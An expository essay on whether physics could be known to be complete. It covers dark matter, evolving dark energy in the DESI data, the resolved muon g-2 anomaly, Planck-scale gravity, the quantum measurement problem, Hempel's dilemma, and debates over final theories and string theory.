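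Profumo (2026), in *Cosmology as Representation*, cautions that the evidence directly establishes a discrepancy between visible matter and gravitational effects, not a kind of particle. That is right, but the discrepancy still shows that something is wrong with the Core Theory as an account of the whole universe. The theory is incomplete if there is a new kind of unseen matter, and false about weak gravity if modified Newtonian dynamics (MOND) is right.

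### Dark energy

In 1997 the cosmologist Joshua Frieman was planning a workshop on the possibility that the universe contained some "missing energy", and only a few dozen people signed up. Early the next year, two teams announced that distant supernovae seemed to be speeding away under some repulsive influence. Frieman recalls in Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) that suddenly everyone wanted to come.

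General relativity can accommodate the acceleration without a new entity, such as a field, or a new law. Einstein's equations allow a cosmological constant, and only the value of that constant has to be set. The constant represents a fixed amount of energy in every cubic metre of space. When distances in the universe double, matter becomes eight times less dense, but the density of this energy stays the same. The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, combines the constant (Λ) with cold, or slow-moving, dark matter.

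The observed energy of empty space is far smaller than physicists would expect. In an effective field theory, this energy is a term of dimension zero, so it should be about the fourth power of the cutoff. With a cutoff of 1 TeV, that is more than 10⁵⁸ times the observed value. The estimate assumes that the unknown coefficient is close to 1, and nobody has explained why that assumption fails so badly for empty space. The estimate for atoms, which uses the same assumption, has separate support from collider experiments.

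The finding that the universe's expansion is accelerating seems secure. A team at Yonsei University in Seoul argued against it in 2025, but *The universe is still accelerating* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) both treat the team's claim as a false alarm. Physicists still disagree about whether dark energy is constant.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, is mapping almost 50 million galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely than chance to lie about 490 million light years apart, on today's scale. By measuring how large this distance looks in different eras, astronomers can work out how fast the universe was expanding. They describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and let w vary as

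w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. A cosmological constant has a w₀ of −1 and a wₐ of 0. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, combined DESI's measurements with the microwave background and one set of supernovae, and got −0.82 and −0.65. With those values, the density of dark energy rose until about four billion years ago and has since fallen by about 8 per cent.

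Physicists measure the strength of such a result in standard deviations, or σ. If dark energy were constant and the errors well understood, chance would produce a 3σ preference for change about once in 370 tries, and a 5σ preference, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics, less than once in a million. The table gives the preference for changing dark energy from DESI and microwave background data combined, without supernovae and with each of three sets of them. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports the original figures, and the later ones come from Adame's team.

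| Supernovae added | DESI, 2025 | DESI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1σ | 2.7σ |
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.0σ |
| Union3 (later Union3.1) | 3.8σ | 3.5σ |
| Dark Energy Survey | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

The figures moved closer together mainly because astronomers reanalysed the supernovae. *Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Dark Energy Survey's figure fell after better calibration between telescopes and an exact treatment of dust. The other two changed when astronomers remeasured the masses of the supernovae's host galaxies, since a supernova's brightness is related to that mass. A companion paper, *Host-Galaxy Mass Measurements of Type Ia Supernovae* (2026), calls the resulting agreement striking. But the rows are not independent evidence, because they all use DESI and the microwave background.

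Camilleri's team merged two of the sets into one of 2,884 supernovae and found a preference of 3.3σ. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a theory for extra adjustable numbers, gave only a weak preference. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) used all six years of the Dark Energy Survey and found 2.2σ from the survey alone, 3.0σ after adding DESI and the microwave background, and 2.6σ with the supernovae left out. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) used new data from the South Pole Telescope and found less than 3σ for two of the three supernova combinations.

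The most prominent critic is George Efstathiou. In *A precise test of the ΛCDM cosmology with baryon acoustic oscillations* (2026), he compares DESI and supernova data without the microwave background and finds a preference for evolving dark energy of only 1.6σ with the merged supernova set. With the Dark Energy Survey's set, the preference is 2.0σ, but it drops to 0.25σ without the nearest supernovae, which other telescopes observed. To be sure that dark energy changes, astronomers would need to match the brightness of near and distant supernovae to about 1 per cent. Efstathiou sees "no compelling case" that dark energy evolves, but Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced" by DESI's result.

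Two further findings are reasons for caution. *Model Predictive Scoring Shows Specific BAO Observations (not SNIa) Drives w₀wₐ Tension* (2026) traces the preference for changing dark energy in DESI's data to a single data point, from galaxies whose light left them six or seven billion years ago. Adame's team added a measurement from a much earlier era, which agrees with a cosmological constant and lies about 2σ from the best fit for changing dark energy.

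The dispute also affects estimates of neutrino mass. If dark energy is constant, DESI and the microwave background imply that the three neutrino masses total less than 0.0592 electronvolts, barely above the minimum of 0.059 that oscillations require. If dark energy changes over time, the limit rises to 0.166. The tension would also ease if free electrons scattered about 9 per cent of the background light on its way to us, rather than the 6 per cent inferred from the Planck satellite. On that assumption, *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) reports a tentative detection of neutrino mass. Adame's team tried something similar and found that DESI's results then agreed with the microwave background but conflicted with the supernova data on how much matter there is.

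If dark energy does change, correcting the theory will take more than adjusting a number. A new field that slowly loses energy would be an addition to existing physics. But in the best fit, w was below −1 in the past and is above it now, and Abbott's team points out that a single ordinary field cannot cross −1. That would require something more complicated, such as a force between dark energy and dark matter, or a new law of gravity. We cannot tell from past theories whether a 3σ result is a fluke.

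### The muon's magnetism

A much stronger discrepancy, in the muon's magnetism, has recently disappeared. The muon acts as a small magnet, and Dirac's equation implies that g, a measure of its magnetic strength, is exactly 2. Virtual particles raise g slightly, and physicists call (g − 2)/2 the magnetic anomaly. Every kind of particle that interacts with the muon contributes to the anomaly, including any undiscovered ones. The *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the anomaly as a test of whether the Standard Model is complete. In most theories with new heavy particles, their effect on the anomaly grows with the square of the mass of the particle being measured, so the muon, which is 207 times as heavy as the electron, is about 43,000 times as sensitive to them.

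An experiment at Brookhaven found that muons are more magnetic than the Standard Model predicted, and the gap grew to about 3.5σ after theorists improved their calculations. Fermilab repeated the experiment with better equipment, storing muons in a magnetic ring and measuring how fast their spins turned. The final result, precise to 127 parts per billion, confirmed Brookhaven's (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*). But the international group of theorists who maintain the prediction revised it in 2025.

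| | Anomaly (units of 10⁻¹¹) | Gap from measurement |
|---|---|---|
| World average of measurements, 2025 | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | |
| Prediction of 2020 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 5.8σ |
| Prediction of 2025 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 0.6σ |

The effect of virtual quarks and gluons is the hardest part to calculate. In 2020 theorists inferred it from experiments in which electrons and positrons collide. A later collision experiment disagreed with the earlier ones, and for the 2025 prediction theorists calculated the effect directly from the Standard Model, on a lattice. The new prediction is less precise, but the gap between prediction and measurement would have closed to less than 1σ even with the old uncertainty.

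Measurements of the muon's magnetic moment no longer give evidence of a missing particle. They do not rule one out, because the prediction is four times less precise than the measurement and nobody has explained why the collision experiments disagree with one another.

So a prediction can fail because of an error in the calculation, even when no entity is missing and the law is true. This also happened with Newton's theory. In 1747 Alexis Clairaut found that the theory seemed to explain only half of the slow turning of the Moon's orbit, and he proposed adding a term to the law of gravity. Two years later he redid the calculation more carefully and found that the original law was enough.

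### Gravity at the Planck scale

No observation yet contradicts general relativity or quantum theory in situations where both matter. Physicists expect a problem because calculations that combine the two theories break down at very short distances.

1. To see detail of size d, one needs waves no longer than about d. Quantum theory gives each of them an energy of at least about ħc/d, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π.
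2. In general relativity, an energy E squeezed into a region smaller than about GE/c⁴ forms a black hole.
3. As d shrinks, the necessary energy grows, and so does the black hole it would make. The two sizes meet when d is about √(ħG/c³), or 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres.

This distance is the Planck length. Using more energy to probe shorter distances would produce a larger black hole instead of revealing finer detail. The corresponding energy is 1.2 × 10²⁸ electronvolts, about 10¹⁵ times what the Large Hadron Collider reaches.

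Effective field theory points to the same energy. At the collider's energies, quantum corrections to gravity are about one part in 10³⁰. Near the Planck energy, all the infinitely many corrections become as large as the main term, and each has a coefficient that physicists would have to measure, so the combined theory would predict nothing. General relativity breaks down even without quantum theory, since it implies that matter collapsing into a black hole reaches a point where the theory's equations no longer work.

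This argument is weaker evidence than an observation, because it extends both theories far beyond where anyone has tested them. Weinberg suggested that the corrections might be related so that only a few measurements would fix them all. Physicists could then keep a field theory of gravity at every energy, with no new entities. String theorists replace particles with tiny vibrating strings and add extra dimensions of space. In loop quantum gravity, areas and volumes come in discrete steps. Most of these proposals replace a law, and some also change what space-time is.

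The historical argument adds something here, because experiments cannot yet test the proposals and physicists have already had to replace Newton's very successful theory of gravity. When Newton's mechanics conflicted with Maxwell's theory of light, physicists replaced Newton's, the older and more trusted theory. That precedent is a reason not to assume that curved space-time is final, though one case is not enough to predict which theory will be replaced this time.

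Even a successful theory might not settle what exists. Profumo's example is a proposed equivalence, discovered in string theory, between a theory with gravity and a theory without gravity that has one fewer dimension. If the two theories predict the same observations in every possible case, we cannot determine by experiment how many dimensions there are. But the best-understood cases of this equivalence describe a universe with a negative cosmological constant, and ours appears to have a positive one.

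### What happens in a measurement

Unlike dark matter or the Planck scale, the measurement problem arises within the everyday range of the Core Theory. Quantum mechanics describes a system by a wave function, from which physicists calculate the probability of each possible result. Arroyo and Arenhart (2020), in *Realismo e metafísica na mecânica quântica*, follow the philosopher Tim Maudlin in stating the problem as a conflict between three assumptions:

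- The wave function describes the system completely.
- It always changes according to the same linear, deterministic equation.
- Measurements have definite results.

Suppose a detector shows "up" when an electron's spin is up and "down" when it is down. If the electron starts in an equal combination of the two and the wave function always evolves linearly, the detector ends in a combination of showing "up" and showing "down". If the wave function also leaves nothing out, there is no further fact about which result occurred. Yet experimenters always see one or the other. At least one of three assumptions must therefore be false: that the wave function always evolves linearly, that it leaves nothing out, or that each measurement has a single result.

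| Account | Assumption given up | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Bohm's mechanics | Completeness | Particles with exact positions, guided by the wave function |
| Collapse theories | One unvarying equation | A wave function that sometimes shrinks at random around one place |
| Everett's many worlds | A single definite result | A wave function with a branch for every result |

Bohm adds entities, collapse theorists replace a law, and Everett keeps the law but accepts many unseen branches. Profumo treats the three as making the same observable predictions. They agree on everything experimenters have tested, but collapse theories differ slightly from the other two in principle. In the best-known collapse theory, a single particle collapses about once in 300 million years, while an object of 10²³ particles undergoes about ten million collapses a second. Collapses should also heat matter very slightly,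 and experiments that failed to find such effects have ruled out some versions of collapse theory. No experiment could distinguish Everett's account from the standard form of Bohm's.

Arroyo and Arenhart doubt that the pessimistic meta-induction adds much here, because someone could look at the same history and be optimistic. They put more weight on the problem that present evidence fits several accounts of quantum mechanics equally well. This differs from Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, since physicists have known Bohm's and Everett's accounts since the 1950s. It is also more immediate, because a realist cannot say which account to believe even if nobody ever replaces quantum mechanics.

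Whether this counts as a gap depends partly on what one expects physics to do. Antirealists can treat the wave function as a means of predicting results, and for them nothing observable is missing. Realists think physics should also describe what produces the results, and by that standard its account of an ordinary laboratory measurement is unfinished.

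## Whether a physical theory could be known to be complete

Physicalism is the view that everything that exists is either physical or depends entirely on physical things. It implies that two physically identical people could not differ in what they feel. Most physicalists define "physical" by reference to physics, but physics is unfinished, which creates a problem called Hempel's dilemma. If "physical" covers only what present physics describes, physicalism is probably false, because present physics probably leaves something out. If it covers whatever a finished physics will describe, nobody yet knows what physicalism means.

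Carl Hempel raised the problem in 1980 against the claim that the language of physics could serve for all of science. He asked which physics its supporters meant. It could not be eighteenth-century physics, which included caloric, and present physics will change too. Geoffrey Hellman extended the problem in 1985 from language to what exists. Tim Crane and D. H. Mellor added that a finished physics might include mental properties. If physicists added pain to their list of basic properties, as they once added electric charge, physicalism would be true by definition, even though its opponents had been right about pain.

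### What the induction adds to the dilemma

Buzaglo (2024), in *Two construals of Hempel's dilemma*, finds two reasons in the literature for doubting that present physics is enough. One is the pessimistic meta-induction. Andrew Melnyk argued in 1997 that past physics has usually turned out to be both false and incomplete, so present physics very likely is too. The other reason, which doesn't depend on the history of physics, is that present physics has known gaps and puzzles.

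If the pessimistic induction is sound, it casts doubt on every part of physics, whereas a gap casts doubt only on the part it is in. J. J. C. Smart relied on this difference in 1978 when he argued that a revolution elsewhere in physics would teach us nothing important about the mind, because brains consist of neurons and neurons are ordinary matter. Bokulich's *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics* (2011) defends the same view, and Carroll's argument about the everyday world supports it. Barbara Montero objects that late nineteenth-century physics also looked nearly complete. It lacked quantum mechanics, which is needed to explain the chemical bonds in a neuron.

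Erez Firt, Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker suggest that a solution to the measurement problem might give minds a role in physics. In *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*, Gyenis (2025) answers that Bohm's mechanics gives the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics without mentioning minds. The known experiments therefore don't require minds to have such a role, though this doesn't prove that they have none.

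Present physics could be incomplete without being nearly as wrong as the induction concludes. If dark matter is a new kind of particle, the Core Theory's list of basic things is too short, even if everything on it exists. But hardly anyone would give up physicalism because of one more particle. Physicalists worry instead that the missing items might be mental, and past changes in physics give little reason to expect that.

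In *Hempel's Dilemma*, Daniel Stoljar rejects the choice between defining "physical" by present physics and defining it by finished physics. Medieval thinkers believed that a thrower gives a stone "impetus", which keeps it moving until it runs out. Impetus is surely a physical property, but it belongs neither to present physics nor to a finished one, because nothing has it. So being physical cannot just mean appearing in one of those two theories. This is a good objection to the dilemma as an argument about the word "physical", but it leaves open whether anyone could know that a list of physical things was complete.

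### Comparing theories by what they can tell apart

Gyenis proposes a form of physicalism, and a matching form of realism, based on which situations a theory can distinguish by observation rather than on any list of what exists.

1. Take a region of space and time, such as the solar system over ten years. A theory allows many descriptions of what might happen there. In Newton's theory these are solutions of the equations of motion.
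2. The region's empirical content, according to the theory, is the set of descriptions that match the measurements made there, to the accuracy the theory allows. Over ten years several Newtonian descriptions match. Over a million years none does, because Mercury's missing 43 arcseconds per century add up to about 119 degrees.
3. The theory's empirical structure is the way it sorts regions into groups. Two regions belong to the same group if they have the same empirical content.
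4. One theory refines another if it distinguishes every pair of regions that the other distinguishes.

For example, thermodynamics cannot distinguish two boxes of gas that have the same pressure, temperature and volume. Statistical mechanics can, because the molecules in the boxes move differently. It also distinguishes any boxes that differ in temperature, so it refines thermodynamics.

Gyenis's physicalism is the claim that physics refines all the other present sciences, including psychology, and will continue to do so. Suppose two women in separate rooms have never seen red, and then one of them does. If a psychologist could discover this by questioning them, a physicist could also detect a difference by measuring how their answers move the air.

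The realism is the claim that later physics refines earlier physics. Gyenis supports it with an optimistic meta-induction, arguing that physics has always kept the ability to draw the distinctions it once drew successfully, so it probably always will. The optimistic induction is compatible with the pessimistic one, because physicists can abandon a posit and keep the observable distinctions. It also has the kind of background fact Norton asks for, since physicists would be very unlikely to discard a theory completely if nothing else could replace its successes.

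The claim about psychology is weaker than it looks, because Gyenis defines refinement only for regions of the actual world. No two actual rooms have the same arrangement of molecules, so physicists could in principle distinguish any two rooms, and physics would refine psychology even if feelings had nothing to do with brains. Extending the definition to merely possible rooms would avoid this problem, but Gyenis leaves that for later work. An antirealist such as van Fraassen could also accept the realism, because it concerns only what theories get right about observations.

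### What the vortices explained

Thomas Kuhn pointed out that a new theory can lose some of the old one's successes. Philosophers call these "Kuhn losses", and a standard example comes from Descartes's theory that vortices carry the planets. A vortex carries everything in it the same way round, which explained why the planets all orbit in the same direction and in nearly the same plane. Newton's law of gravity allows orbits in either direction and at any tilt, so it did not explain this arrangement, which Newton attributed to God. Immanuel Kant in 1755 and Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1796 proposed that the Sun and planets formed from one rotating cloud, and astronomers still accept a version of this explanation.

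Gyenis replies that the supposed losses he knows of either involve a loss of explanation but not of prediction, or concern equations that physicists never gave up. The vortex case partly supports this. Newtonians could still record which way each planet moved and calculate where it would be next. They also did better with comets, since Halley's comet orbits in the opposite direction to the planets, which is hard to explain if a vortex carries it.

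But Newtonians did lose a prediction. In 1700 a believer in vortices could have predicted that any undiscovered planet would orbit in the same direction as the known ones, as Uranus and Neptune do. Newton's law gave no reason to expect this. Gyenis's definition does not count this as a loss, because it measures what a theory can distinguish, not what the theory rules out. By that measure, a theory that allowed planets to move in any way would do as well as Newton's.

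The loss was small, and the rotating cloud later made up for it. So the record supports a more modest optimism, that physicists nearly always keep the predictions that worked or find another way to make them. That is a good reason to trust present physics where experimenters have tested it, but no reason to think nothing is left to discover.

### Hawking's even odds

Some physicists have thought that discoveries in physics would soon end. In 1980 Stephen Hawking gave a lecture called "Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?", reprinted in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays* (Hawking 1994). He thought that by the end of the century physicists might have a unified theory that described "all possible observations". To count as complete, the theory would also have to explain how the universe began and contain no numbers that physicists could adjust to fit the data.

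Hawking knew that earlier predictions of the end of physics had been wrong. Around 1900, he said, people expected to explain everything by the mechanics of continuous matter. In the late 1920s, soon after Dirac found his equation for the electron, Max Born told visitors to Göttingen that physics as they knew it would be over in six months. Physicists then discovered the neutron and the nuclear forces.

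Hawking's candidate for a complete theory in 1980 was N = 8 supergravity, an extension of general relativity with 163 kinds of particle. He hoped that the infinities in its calculations would all cancel. By 1985 most of its supporters had moved to string theory, although nobody had shown that the infinities did not cancel. In his White House talk *Science in the Next Millennium*, Hawking recalled giving even odds in 1980 that physicists would find the complete theory within twenty years. It now seemed "about the same distance away", but he offered the same odds for the next twenty years. In an interview with Roger Highfield (2001), he postponed the likely date to the end of the twenty-first century.

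One failed forecast is weak evidence that there is no final theory, but Hawking's argument for an end also has a gap. He argued that the sequence of discoveries from atoms to nuclei, then to protons and neutrons, then to quarks, cannot go on forever, because space and time should stop behaving smoothly at the Planck length. *Theories of Everything* (2012) discusses a similar view, that physics will burn itself out, and compares physics to the exploration of the globe. But explorers could work out the size of the Earth before they had mapped it. The Planck length may limit how small the smallest layer can be, but it doesn't determine how many kinds of thing there are at larger scales. Dark matter, for example, could be a light particle that hardly interacts with anything.

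Hawking (2002), in *Godel and the End of Physics*, gave up the expectation of a final theory. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms of a suitable kind leaves some truths of arithmetic unprovable. His proof uses a statement that refers to itself. Hawking suggested that self-reference may make physics incomplete too, because physicists and their theories are part of the universe they describe. He added that a region of space can hold only so much information before it collapses into a black hole, which limits how detailed a prediction can be.

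The laws of physics could be complete even if physicists can never work out all their consequences, so the comparison with Gödel does not show that there are no final laws. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, squares on a grid switch on and off according to a few rules. These rules are complete, although no general method can determine what every starting pattern will eventually do.

### When nobody can find an alternative

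In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), Steven Weinberg hoped that physicists would recognise a final theory by its rigidity, meaning that nobody could alter it slightly without making it inconsistent. He thought quantum mechanics already had some of this quality. When he tried to make it slightly nonlinear in the late 1980s, other physicists found that the change would generally allow signals faster than light. Rigidity is a good reason to doubt that a theory needs a small correction. It is weaker evidence against rivals of a completely different kind, and neither relativity nor quantum mechanics was a small alteration of Newton's mechanics.

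The philosopher Richard Dawid has argued that a lack of rivals can be evidence for a theory. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) summarises the three arguments of his 2013 book on string theory. The first is that physicists have found no other consistent theory of all the forces, including gravity. The second is that string theory explains things nobody designed it to explain, such as the entropy of black holes. The third is that earlier theories that physicists accepted for lack of alternatives later passed experimental tests.

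A failed search for rival theories could count as evidence for a theory that physicists already know. Suppose that either two or a hundred possible theories meet the requirements, that both numbers are equally likely, and that each possible theory is equally likely to be right. The known theory then has a 25.5 per cent chance of being right. Suppose also that a long search for rivals would fail 50 per cent of the time if there were two theories, but only 5 per cent of the time if there were a hundred. A failed search would then raise the known theory's chance to about 46 per cent.

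Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives directly challenges this reasoning. If physicists regularly overlook existing rivals, the search might be as likely to fail with a hundred theories as with two, and its failure would then leave the chance at 25.5 per cent. The initial estimate of how many theories there are also matters. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) reports Dawid's reply that the necessary starting probabilities are plausible in a successful field of research. The argument then depends on past successes, and general relativity is an awkward example because Einstein was checking his theory against Mercury's orbit as he developed it, and there were rivals at the time.

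Whether string theory has rivals also depends on what a rival must do. Carlo Rovelli points out that the argument's strength varies with a theorist's assumptions. Loop quantum gravity is a rival if the goal is only a quantum theory of gravity, but not if the theory must also unify the other forces. In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), Daniele Oriti finds Dawid's treatment of string theory too generous, and notes that cautious scientists usually claim only to have the best available theory. That is a good reason to keep working on a theory, but it does little to show that the theory is final.

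### A final theory that nobody has finished

Dawid (2018), in *Chronic Incompleteness, Final Theory Claims, and the Lack of Free Parameters*, calls a theory final if no data anyone could gather would conflict with it. String theory has some features one would expect of such a theory. It covers every force, leaving nothing to unify, and it contains no adjustable pure numbers for a deeper theory to explain.

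String theory also seems to have a shortest length. A world with a rolled-up dimension of radius r has the same physics as one with radius 1/r, measured in string lengths. A statement about a distance shorter than the string length is therefore equivalent to one about a longer distance, and there is nothing new to find at smaller scales. Dawid admits that this argument looks circular, because it holds only if string theory is right at those scales. He thinks it still has some force when combined with the lack of alternatives to the theory.

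String theory remains unfinished after half a century. *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025) notes that nobody knows the theory's fundamental equations of motion. Physicists usually develop a quantum theory by starting with an easy case, in which an adjustable number, such as the strength of a force, is very small. String theory has no such number, because the theory itself has to determine how strong the forces are. Dawid suspects that this lack of adjustable numbers makes the theory look final and also keeps it unfinished.

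If Dawid is right, finding the final theory would not end fundamental physics, since working out that theory might take forever. It would also be hard to know that the theory was final, because nobody can check that a theory agrees with every observation without knowing what it predicts.

### Cartwright and Duff on unification

At a debate in London in 2007, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright used the pessimistic meta-induction against the search for a unified theory. Duff (2011) quotes her argument and replies to it in *String and M-theory*. Cartwright argued that our best past theories have all proved wrong, that physicists have made thousands of failed attempts at unification, and that they have discarded many unifications that once succeeded. She concluded that the handful that survive do not outweigh these failures, so a theory's ability to unify things is no sign that it is true.

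Duff, a string theorist, asked whether Cartwright would stand where Newton's mechanics predicts a cannonball will land. Newton's theory works within limits, and Einstein's works both within and beyond them. Duff sees this as part of a history of successful unification, in which Newton explained falling bodies and planets with one theory and Maxwell did the same for electricity and magnetism. He adds that giving up because most attempts fail would be like a football team going home because it had not scored by half-time.

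The cannonball example shows that Newton's predictions are still good, which Cartwright need not deny, but not that gravity is a force. The football comparison answers the point about failed attempts, but not the one about unifications that succeeded and were later discarded. However, Cartwright gave no count of unifications to set against Duff's examples, and some unifications have outlasted the entities posited with them. For example, physicists still treat electricity and magnetism as one subject, although they have abandoned the ether.

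Even a successful unification would not show that physics was complete. The theory that unites electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force has passed every major test, but it leaves out gravity and dark matter. Duff also concedes that the equations of M-theory, the proposed theory behind the different versions of string theory, have a great many solutions, and that nobody knows which, if any, describes our universe.

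### Three kinds of completeness

Smart needed only a complete physics of ordinary matter, Hawking wanted a theory of everything anyone could observe, and physicalism is about everything that exists. A claim of completeness needs different evidence in each case.

| What the theory must include | Evidence against completeness | Evidence for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that makes a measurable difference under stated conditions | A conflicting result under those conditions | Searches that would have found anything missing |
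| Everything that anyone could observe | A conflicting result anywhere | Arguments that no rival theories or new phenomena remain |
| Everything that exists | The discovery of something new | Nothing from observation alone |

Physicists can have good evidence that a theory is complete within a domain if they search for missing particles and forces and find none, as Carroll argues. The conclusion depends on the theory used to plan the search, but physicists can test that theory too, and they can specify the accuracy they need. A physicalist about the mind may need physics to be complete only at the energies found in brains.

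Completeness about everything observable is much harder to establish, because physicists cannot run every possible experiment. A theory that derived the 24 numbers Hawking says physicists have to measure and insert into the Standard Model would have stronger support than any present candidate, but the evidence would still come from conditions physicists had already explored. The pessimistic meta-induction doesn't help physicists recognise a final theory either, because a true final theory would have the same abandoned predecessors as a false one. Buzaglo points out that every future physics will at some time be the current one, and the induction will then apply to it.

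Even a theory that correctly predicted every observation might leave out something that exists. For example, if the standard form of Bohm's mechanics is right, Everett's many-worlds account leaves out particles with exact positions, and no experiment could reveal the omission. A realist might prefer Everett's account because it has fewer basic ingredients, but an antirealist will ask why the simpler account should be the true one. There could also be things that never affect anything we can observe. We have no reason to believe in any particular one of them, but observation could not show that there are none.
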